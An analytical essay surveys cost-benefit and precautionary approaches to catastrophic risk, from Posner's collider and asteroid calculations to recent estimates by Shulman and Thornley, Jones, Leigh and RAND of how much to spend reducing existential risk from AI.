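Suppose that CERN's argument gives an annual risk of 1 in 500 million. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds about 0.000000002 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.0000001. The total is about 1 in 9.8 million, and 98 percent of it comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake. This is almost exactly Posner's figure, so at $50,000 a life the collider again fails a cost-benefit test.

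A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not obviously too high. The Brookhaven group changed its middle estimate tenfold between the draft and the final version. Posner also had doubts because the laboratory had chosen the four physicists who made its first safety assessment, and he thought the collider's success would help all their careers.

The weak point is the 1 in 10,000, because nobody knows how likely the disaster is if the argument fails. Finding a hole in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and someone who thinks strangelets absurd on other grounds might put the risk in that case at 1 in a billion, so that the correction would make no practical difference. The correction also shrinks quickly when there are several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong only one time in a million, and the second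 half of the sum falls to 1 in 10 billion. The physicists had both a theoretical case and the evidence of the Moon, though how independent these are is a question for physicists.

Ord and Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so this is existential risk research, and it deals with colliders, which Posner's book also discusses. The resemblance alone is poor evidence that they took anything from him, because the formula is elementary probability and physicists had been arguing in public about collider safety for a decade.

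### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

For most catastrophes Posner had no probability that he trusted, so he turned the calculation round. If E is the present yearly spending on a risk, L the loss and P its annual probability, then

implied P = E / L

If the real probability is clearly much higher than the implied one, the government is spending too little. To apply the test, an official only needs to know whether the real probability is above or below the implied one.

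A similar calculation was already familiar from ordinary regulation. Dividing the cost of a rule by the number of deaths it prevents gives the value of life that the rule implies. Posner cited American figures ranging from $100,000 for deaths from unvented space heaters to $92 billion for deaths from two herbicides in drinking water.

The method works best for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the real probabilities. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on its catalogue of near-Earth objects. Posner priced the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid, which would kill nearly everyone, at his $600 trillion. Dividing $4 million by $600 trillion gives an implied probability of 1 in 150 million a year, though Parson gives it as roughly 1 in 100 million. Since such asteroids strike once every 50 to 100 million years, the spending looks about right, or at worst a third of what it should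 be.

The result is very different for the two-kilometre asteroid. NASA was spending $4 million a year, and an impact would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 750 million, but a British task force had estimated it at 1 in 250,000. At that probability, the expected loss was $12 billion a year, about 3,000 times NASA's spending.

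Much of the contrast between the two sizes of asteroid comes from the different values placed on a life, so it does not by itself show that the smaller asteroid is the greater concern. At $7 million for each person then alive, the spending on ten-kilometre asteroids implies a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, which is between 100 and 200 times too low. In this case, valuing a life at $50,000 made the argument more cautious but also hid a reason to spend more.

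The report of Posner's talk in Reason gives different odds for the strike that kills 1.5 billion people, 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million. Those odds fit the ten-kilometre asteroid, so either Posner or the reporter probably mixed up the two cases. Even at those odds, the expected loss would be $30 million to $60 million a year, roughly eight to fifteen times the spending.

### Totals and margins

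Parson's main objection was that a budget should depend on how much good the next dollar does, which the method can't show by comparing total expected loss with total spending. If nothing can be done about a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however large the expected loss. If a cheap measure removes a risk completely, the right amount is the price of that measure, which may be far below the expected loss.

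He made the point exact by supposing that spending reduces the probability according to

P = kE^(−a)

where k is a constant and a measures how well spending works. If a is 1, doubling the budget halves the risk. If a is 0.1, doubling the budget cuts the risk by only about 7 percent. Society wants to keep the sum of what it spends and what it can expect to lose, E + PL, as small as possible. At the best level of spending, one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

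akE^(−a−1)L = 1

Multiplying both sides by E, and writing P for kE^(−a), gives E = aPL, so that

E / L = aP

Posner's test compares E / L with P, which is correct only if a equals 1. If a is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the remaining expected loss, so a government spending the right amount would appear, by Posner's test, to be spending only a tenth of what it should.

Posner should have known this. His method is a variant of Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is liable for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. Posner himself had pointed out in 1972 that Hand's test leads people to take the right amount of care if it compares the cost of a little more care with the harm that the extra care prevents.

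How much this weakens the case for spending more depends on how far PL exceeds E. One more dollar is worth spending whenever a times PL / E is greater than 1. For two-kilometre asteroids PL / E is about 3,000, so the case holds unless a is below 1/3,000, which would mean that doubling the budget cuts the risk by less than about 0.02 percent. The effect would be that small if the budget paid only for telescopes and nobody could act on what they found. Parson noted that nobody was then developing a way to deflect an asteroid.

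A direct calculation avoids the problem. Posner thought an asteroid defence system might cost a few billion dollars, spread over some years. If it cost $3 billion, the interest at 3 percent would be $90 million a year. Ignoring upkeep, the system would pay for itself by removing less than 1 percent of the $12 billion expected annual loss. This argument is stronger than the inverse one because it concerns something a government could buy. Parson agreed that the case for doing more about asteroids was clear.

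The gap between spending and expected loss is much smaller for climate change. Posner supposed that an abrupt change would permanently reduce American output by 20 percent, at a present cost of about $67 trillion. He calculated that spending of $1.7 billion implied a probability of 1 in 388,000 a year, and repeated the figure in his 2005 talk. Parson found an arithmetic error and corrected the figure to 1 in 39,000. He then added the spending on energy technology that Posner had left out, assumed that the disaster was some decades away, and got about 1 in 10,000. He thought the real probability was somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and several percent over a whole century. That range includes 1 in 10,000 a year, so the spending might have been about right. Because the gap is so small, the conclusion depends on the value of a.

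For bioterrorism, the difficulty is deciding what counts as spending. Posner imagined an attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, plus $300 trillion for other harm, the loss is $1 quadrillion, and spending $2 billion a year on biodefence implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason objected that he should also have counted intelligence work, military operations against terrorists and medical research that would help in an outbreak, and guessed that the implied probability was then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Those figures require $100 billion to $1 trillion a year of relevant spending, which is a generous count. Parson guessed that the real probability was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. On most combinations of these guesses, Posner's conclusion that too little is spent still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

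Parson thought money was a poor measure of the effort against bioterrorism, because the main precautions are police powers, limits on research and restrictions on civil liberties. Posner counted what Americans were already spending but left these measures out. The inverse method can suggest that a country is doing too little, but it doesn't help in choosing between a larger vaccine budget and a law on who may work with smallpox.

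### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If human extinction is valued as a $600 trillion loss, removing a 1-in-10-million chance of it is worth $60 million. The loss grows with the number of future people counted. Phillips-Robins compares reducing air pollution, which is certain to save thousands of lives, with research into stopping terrorists from making especially deadly bioweapons. If preventing extinction is valued highly enough, the research is worth more at almost any chance of success above zero. Philosophers call this result fanaticism. A related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, is about whether an unsupported claim that an action might end the world is reason enough not to take that action.

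Posner guarded against this with a cutoff. Analysis takes money and attention, so he wanted officials to rank threats by expected cost and ignore those below some point. He put comets below the cutoff because only about 1 percent as many comets as asteroids come close enough to be dangerous. Stone replied by citing astronomers who believe many comets are too dark for telescopes to find, and that they may be the greater danger. A cutoff saves effort only if officials are right about which threats fall below it, and finding that out takes some of the analysis the cutoff was meant to avoid.

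Phillips-Robins also sets out a problem of principle with refusing to follow small probabilities. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than certainly saving one. It seems just as reasonable to accept another very slight fall in the probability in return for a vastly larger number of lives, and then another. After about 460,000 steps, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 percent, and further steps can keep lowering it without end. Anyone who rejects the end of the series has to say which step was wrong, even though each one looks like an improvement.

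Phillips-Robins's practical answer is that enormous claims deserve less belief. Suppose experience with some type of programme suggests that its effects are usually no larger than about 1 unit, good or bad, and somebody claims an effect of size B with a margin of error as large as the claim. The standard formula for combining past experience with a noisy estimate then gives an expected effect of B / (1 + B²). This shrinks as large claims grow, so a claim of 10 units gives an expected effect of about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 units gives about 0.001. The correction for flawed arguments also treats an extreme number as partly a sign that someone has made a mistake, but it raises the estimate of a risk that experts call negligible, while this one lowers the estimate of what a grand project will achieve.

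How much this helps depends on the margin of error. If the error grows more slowly than the claim, huge claims can still dominate the calculation. For an event that has never happened, researchers have little experience from which to judge how fast the error grows.

The economist Martin Weitzman found another way the calculation can break down, one that does not need a far-fetched story. It arises from fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins illustrates them with share prices. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 was 50.3 percent, while the largest rise expected under a bell curve with the same average and spread is about 16 percent.

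Weitzman was concerned with how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The official estimate gave a 90 percent chance of between two and five degrees, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more than five. The evidence is not enough to tell whether the probabilities follow a bell curve, which leaves little chance of more than six degrees, or a curve with a fat tail, which gives more than a 1 percent chance of exceeding ten.

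His "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with the usual assumption that losing a dollar hurts more when people have fewer dollars left. As a simplified example, suppose that catastrophes come in sizes, and that each size leaves people with half as much to live on as the size below it and is twice as bad. If each size is also only a tenth as likely as the one below, it adds only a fifth as much to the expected harm, and the total soon levels off. But suppose that the probability falls more slowly, in proportion to 1 divided by the cube of the size. Size 5 is then 51 percent as likely as size 4, and size 10 is 73 percent as likely as size 9. Because each size is still twice as bad as the one below, every size from 5 on adds more to the total than the one before it, and the expected harm has no limit.

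Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk a little. Phillips-Robins instead argues that there must be a largest possible loss. Nothing can be worse for humanity than extinction, and people accept some risk of death for other benefits, which suggests that even extinction is not infinitely bad. A calculation that stops at the largest possible loss will give a finite answer.

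It is hard to decide where the calculation should stop. In the example, stopping at size 10 leaves people with about a thousandth of what they had, and stopping at size 20 leaves them with about a millionth. Few people would see much difference between those two outcomes, but the expected harm is more than fifty times as large in the second calculation. Posner's $600 trillion and the $42 quadrillion are both stopping points of this kind.

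Phillips-Robins takes the $600 trillion and the collider from Posner to show how fanaticism arises. This only just counts as engagement, because removing the citation would remove a number and an example, but any other very large number would have served. Phillips-Robins advises starting with cost-benefit analysis, treating the results as a rough guide, and requiring a convincing case in words whenever the numbers depend on a tiny probability of a huge loss. In a lecture on human extinction that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the speaker similarly held that probabilities nobody can specify make cost-benefit analysis harder to apply, but that abandoning it would leave governments with no disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

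## Cost-benefit estimates of existential risk from AI

Three years after Posner's book, Jason Matheny, who became president of the RAND Corporation in 2022, worked out what it would cost to save a year of human life by preventing extinction. His article, "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007), used asteroids as its example. He supposed that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting them would halve a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time:

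10 billion people × 1.6 million years × 1/2,000,000 = 8 billion life-years

That comes to $2.50 per life-year. American analysts often treat a medical treatment as good value at $50,000.

Matheny and Posner both multiplied a small probability by the value of a great many lives, but Matheny's calculation does not depend on Posner's work, and the two differ on the most important input, the number of future people counted. Posner doubled the living population as a rough allowance for later generations, while Matheny counted all of them. If the system protected only 10 billion living people with 40 years left each, it would save 200,000 life-years at $100,000 each and fail the $50,000 test.

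Shulman and Thornley criticise Matheny's method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* He valued the benefit from the perspective of a longtermist, someone particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, and then compared the result with a threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A government that funded everything passing such a test would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

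### Counting only people now alive

Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted an argument that works even if we give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from Toby Ord. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. His figure for AI combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance that it then leads to catastrophe.

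If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent a decade. An average American then has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the decade. Biodefence would cost about $176 billion, and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens another $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and the same for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package lowers the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and calculate the benefit in four steps:

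1. At least 5 in every 9 people die in a global catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

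The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost by $246 billion. Americans already alive gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, is also more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

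Posner's collider calculation has the same form but very different inputs:

| | Posner | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake | 12 billion, half of them future people | 330 million Americans, of whom 5 in 9 die |
| Value of a life | $50,000 | $7 million |
| Total loss | $600 trillion | $1.3 quadrillion |
| Change in risk | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1,000 over a decade |
| Discount rate | 3 percent | 7 percent |

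Shulman and Thornley put a higher dollar value on the deaths of 183 million Americans than Posner put on the end of humanity. At Posner's $50,000 a life, the benefit of their package would be less than $5 billion, and it would fail a cost-benefit test badly. But Posner meant that figure for risks below one in a million. The package cuts each American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 18,000. That is close to the 1 in 10,000 that researchers typically use when they ask people what they would pay for safety, so the higher value applies under Posner's own rule.

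The result for the whole package is weak evidence about AI, which in these figures accounts for more than half of the risk but only about 3 percent of the cost. The measures against pandemics pass the cost-benefit test even if they only make another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely, and such pandemics have happened about once a century. The spending on AI has no comparable support. However, that spending is small, at $10 billion, and would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

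In one note, Shulman and Thornley call Posner a precedent for their approach. In another, they credit him and Bostrom with seeing that placing a very high value on future generations could justify extreme sacrifices now. They cite Posner but do not engage with his work, since they use none of his figures and their argument would stand without either note.

### Why the far future should not set the budget

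Shulman and Thornley object that longtermist policy would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice by people now alive is worth making for a slightly smaller chance of extinction. A government that accepted this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a tiny risk. It might also build isolated underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut Social Security and medical care to pay for them. Voters would remove such a government, and many people reject its moral premise.

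Cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it starts from what citizens will pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This can be true only if the cheap measures that protect living people also provide most of the protection that policy can give future generations. Refuges are an exception, since they help civilisation recover but save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade the public to support refuges, and governments then to spend what people are willing to pay for them.

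This is an argument about what democracies can sustain, so a committed longtermist can accept it without giving up any moral belief. But it assumes that governments act on cost-benefit analysis once they have it. That assumption has weakened in the United States since 2025, as agencies have begun to leave benefits out of their decisions.

### Charles Jones on the size of the budget

Shulman and Thornley tested a single package, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large the budget should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of the US population and led Americans to give up economic activity worth about 4 percent of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

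In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk. The best division is the one at which another dollar spent on safety would cost exactly as much wellbeing now as it gains in expected future wellbeing:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk that remains. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1 percent and v at 180, which he regards as cautious. The product of the three is 1.8 percent.

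Multiplying both sides of this condition by consumption gives spending equal to elasticity times risk times loss, which is the formula E = aPL from Parson's criticism of Posner. Jones probably did not get the condition from Parson or Posner, since economists routinely set the cost of the last dollar equal to its benefit. He cites Posner only once, alongside Matheny, for the general claim that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks.

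The full model also needs an assumption about how well spending works. In the baseline case, the extinction risk is 1 percent over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
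|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

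These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. In the baseline case, people spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $134,000 each at present incomes. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version appears to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of lost consumption.

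The same problem appears in Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile. He multiplies the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by the value of removing all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's income). Spending is worthwhile if the product exceeds 1, and he gets 3. Including the cost of all ten years cancels the 10 and reduces the product to 0.3, so the best budget in the baseline case is zero. The 1.8 percent from the short formula is also a single payment for the whole period, not an annual rate.

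The corrected equations again support heavy spending if the risk is higher. At a risk of 5 percent, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, they give about 8 percent of GDP a year with the other baseline inputs unchanged. Because the results are so sensitive to the assumed risk, they should not carry much weight in a budget.

Jones is also far more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much spending can reduce the risk. He assumes that a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would lower it by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by a tenth of a point, which makes each dollar 28 times as effective. Neither figure for the reduction is based on measurements. Part of the difference may be that Shulman and Thornley's package includes cheap measures against pandemics.

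Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, used these results in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He said that Jones's model could justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year even with no concern for future generations. He gave more than 8 percent as the baseline result, but in Jones's paper 8.1 percent is the average of the random runs.

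Leigh explained why extinction differs from a very deep recession, but did not produce his own estimate. Economists add up wellbeing over time, and he multiplies each year's wellbeing by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers wellbeing for some years, while extinction reduces it to zero in every later year. Growth that raises both income and the chance of extinction may therefore do more harm than good.

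Leigh also distinguished dangerous capability from defensive capacity. A company that builds a more powerful AI system earns money from it, while much of the benefit of a safety technique goes to its rivals and the public, so companies invest too much in capability and too little in safety. He also argued that governments leave the cost to others and that politicians get no credit for preventing disasters. Posner had described similar obstacles twenty years earlier, but Leigh does not mention him and cites a later book by Sunstein instead. These arguments are standard in economics, and Leigh could have found them almost anywhere.

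### Which inputs decide the answer

In October 2025, researchers at RAND published a study of what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis is also a way to find a threshold, but this similarity is only weak evidence that the RAND researchers drew on him. Circular A-4 already recommends break-even calculations to American regulators.

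A simple example shows where the threshold lies. Suppose the US government spends $100 billion now on reducing the risk from AI, ten times what Shulman and Thornley allow. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans ten years from now, that each life is worth $10 million, and that the discount rate is 3 percent. The loss is then $3.3 quadrillion, or about $2.46 quadrillion in present value. If P is the chance of catastrophe during the decade and r is the fraction of that chance the programme removes, then

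benefit / cost = P × r × $2.46 quadrillion / $100 billion

| Chance of catastrophe in the decade | Programme removes 0.1 percent of the risk | Removes 1 percent | Removes 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 percent | 0.2 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 5 percent | 1.2 | 12 | 123 |

The programme is worth its cost if the ratio is above 1, which requires it to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 25,000. Raising the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million only triples the ratio, and raising the discount rate to 7 percent cuts it by about a third. The two inputs in the table matter much more, because informed people disagree about each by a factor of ten or a hundred. If the official used Posner's $50,000 per life, every ratio would be divided by 200, so that choice would matter as much as either input.

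### Judged probabilities and untested measures

None of the probabilities in these calculations comes from a record of past events. Leigh contrasted them with the annual chance of a house fire, which he put at about 1 in 300 and which insurers can price from many years of data. Shulman and Thornley concede that their estimates for AI are more speculative than those for nuclear war or pandemics. They also mention an earlier survey in which small changes in wording shifted AI researchers' answers by an implausible amount.

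The estimates are also less independent than they look. Shulman and Thornley's 17 percent comes from Ord's figures, and Leigh opened his lecture with Ord's total of 1 in 6. Jones gave every risk between 0 and 2 percent an equal chance in his random runs, which fixes the average at 1 percent even though it looks neutral.

Shulman and Thornley answer that a rough estimate is enough if the risk is clearly above the level at which a measure pays for itself. Ord's estimate of 10 percent over a century is about 1 percent a decade, so the $100 billion programme would have to remove only about 0.4 percent of the risk to be worth its cost. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 percent by 2100 is about 0.05 percent a decade if spread evenly, and the programme would then have to remove 8 percent of the risk. This is a good reply to someone who is unsure which estimate is right, but it fails against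 someone who puts the risk below 1 in 25,000 a decade, because the programme would then not be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk.

Leigh suggested that, with so thin a record, official estimates may be lower than the true risk, but they may just as easily be higher. His stronger argument was that extinction leaves nobody to learn from the mistake, which is a reason for caution even if the estimates are right on average. Some scholars deny that such judgements are probabilities at all, and if they are right, the calculation needs a different rule.

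The effect of spending is even harder to estimate than the probability of catastrophe. To make their estimate precise, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, but the thought experiment is not evidence for that figure.

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists about 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds of questions in early 2025. On the whole, the specialists had limited optimism that the measures were feasible.

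A law that would work adds nothing to r, the effect of spending, if Congress never passes it. Research is easier because a government can simply pay for it, but it lowers the risk only if the companies building AI use the results. The best reply is again that the threshold is low. A 1-in-65,000 effect from $10 billion of AI research is a modest hope, as long as the research does not also help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

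### Growth against the risk of extinction

So far the only cost has been the money spent. A measure that delays AI also delays whatever good AI would do, and that could be a much larger cost. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, modelled this choice two years before his paper on spending. In the first version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. People should continue until

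v = g / δ

where v is now the value of one year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6.

Suppose AI raises growth (g) to 10 percent a year and the annual existential risk (δ) is 1 percent. Then g / δ is 10. This is higher than 6, the starting value of v, so people should start using AI. As they grow richer, they value their lives more and v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2 percent, g / δ is only 5, so they should never start.

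How long people should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. People should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

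In the second version, society faces the whole extinction risk once, at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | AI raises growth to 10 percent | The same, and AI halves death rates | AI gives unlimited consumption at once | The same, and AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
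| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because the value of extra years does not diminish the way the value of extra consumption does. The median estimate of 5 percent in the survey by Grace and colleagues is just above the largest justifiable risk if γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, but far below it if AI also doubles life expectancy.

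Giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. The acceptable risk fell if AI brought only wealth, but rose above 90 percent if AI also halved death rates, because all the later generations would live longer too. This result depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this assumption, and that rejecting it could lower the acceptable risk.

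These benefits are a strong argument against giving up AI permanently but a much weaker one against making it safer, because the second version compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk would give up only ten years of the benefits, and Jones says that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Safety research that doesn't delay AI would cost only the money spent on it.

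Jones's analysis is closer to Posner's than Shulman and Thornley's is, because Jones counts the benefits of a dangerous technology, as Posner did with the scientific value of the collider. But Jones only lists Posner's book among works that raised serious concerns about AI. That description is generous, since Posner left AI for later decades.

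## Choosing a rule when no probability can be given

Jones could weigh growth against extinction only because he put a number on the yearly risk. Someone who thinks such numbers are meaningless needs a rule that works without them, and the best-known candidate is the precautionary principle. Its versions differ so much that a sensible person can accept one and reject another.

### Weak and strong precaution

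The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Officials still have to decide whether a measure is worth its cost.

The Wingspread Declaration, which came out of a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, contains a strong form of the precautionary principle. It covers any activity that threatens to harm health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature had included a similar rule in 1982, that an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its possible harms.

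The difference matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a company wants to sell a pesticide that nobody has studied for longer than two years. Under the Rio version, a government that fears serious damage may restrict the pesticide without waiting for a longer study, but if the government does nothing, the company can sell the pesticide. Under the Wingspread version, the company can't sell it until the company has shown that it is safe.

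In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) did not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, which he compared to buying smoke detectors and fastening seat belts. He took the strong form to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To be fair to its supporters, he added a low threshold of scientific plausibility, so that one eccentric's fears would not be enough to require regulation.

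### Why the strong form forbids every course

Sunstein objected that the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, and so gives no guidance.

His example is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit would cause more than 100 deaths a year, so the strong principle forbids keeping it. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year, and spending on regulation may also cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much spending leads to one death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At $7 million, the new limit would cause almost 30 deaths a year and might prevent as few as six, so the strong principle forbids it too.

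Sunstein acknowledged that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths, and he did not claim that the stricter limit would kill more people than it saved. His objection holds even if the link is only possible, because the strong principle applies to possible harms. The same problem arises with nuclear power, since banning it may mean burning more coal.

Sunstein thought that so many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so harm to a patient from a new drug seems worse than the death of a patient waiting for it. Many people also believe that nature is benign, which makes a new technology look like the only source of danger. When people overlook the dangers of regulating, the principle seems clearly to favour regulation.

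A defender of the principle could answer that officials already neglect distant dangers and that the principle corrects for this. Sunstein accepted that it might do some good in this way, but he pointed out that officials may just as easily neglect the people who would gain from a technology, such as poor farmers who might benefit from modified crops. He was more sympathetic to a redesigned principle that would have officials pay careful attention to improbable catastrophes and weigh them against the risks of preventing them, and he wrote one four years later.

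### The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without justification when they would have to pay for a precaution now and its benefits would come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe.

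Posner's arithmetic already includes expected value, so an official who does the arithmetic needs no special principle to take it into account. The reason about delay supports binding politicians to do what a good analysis recommends. Officials need a different way of deciding only when no probability can be given.

This new principle avoids the paralysis objection because it applies only to catastrophes and lets officials consider a precaution's costs and the new risks it creates. As a result, it no longer gives an automatic answer. Someone still has to judge how much cost is too much, without the probability that would normally settle the question.

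### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you get $100 if it goes well and are shot if it goes wrong. In the second, you get $50 if it goes well and a slap on the wrist if it goes wrong. You don't know how likely either gamble is to go wrong. Under maximin, you ignore the prizes, compare being shot with being slapped, and take the $50 gamble.

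That is clearly sensible here, but maximin can also be absurd. Gardiner took his account of when to use it from John Rawls, whose theory of justice asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls called maximin an unusual rule, and he thought it plausible when three things are true:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only with extreme uncertainty.
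- The chooser cares very little for anything to be gained above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the rule worked best when all three conditions held to the highest degree. Gardiner turned the conditions into the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, under which people should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold. He also required the threat to be realistic, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for any choice.

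Gardiner believed that climate change met the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He made a similar case for genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster had defended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein later remarked that both examples look badly out of date. Since both technologies could be presented at the time as dangers of unknown probability, the examples are a reason to be careful about applying the rule to a new technology.

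The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If people can remove a risk of catastrophe whose probability is unknown for $1, they should obviously pay. Disputes arise because precautions are expensive. Sunstein doubted that anyone could care very little about the losses from doing everything possible against climate change, which would include much higher energy prices and more poverty. He said the same of artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst case would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

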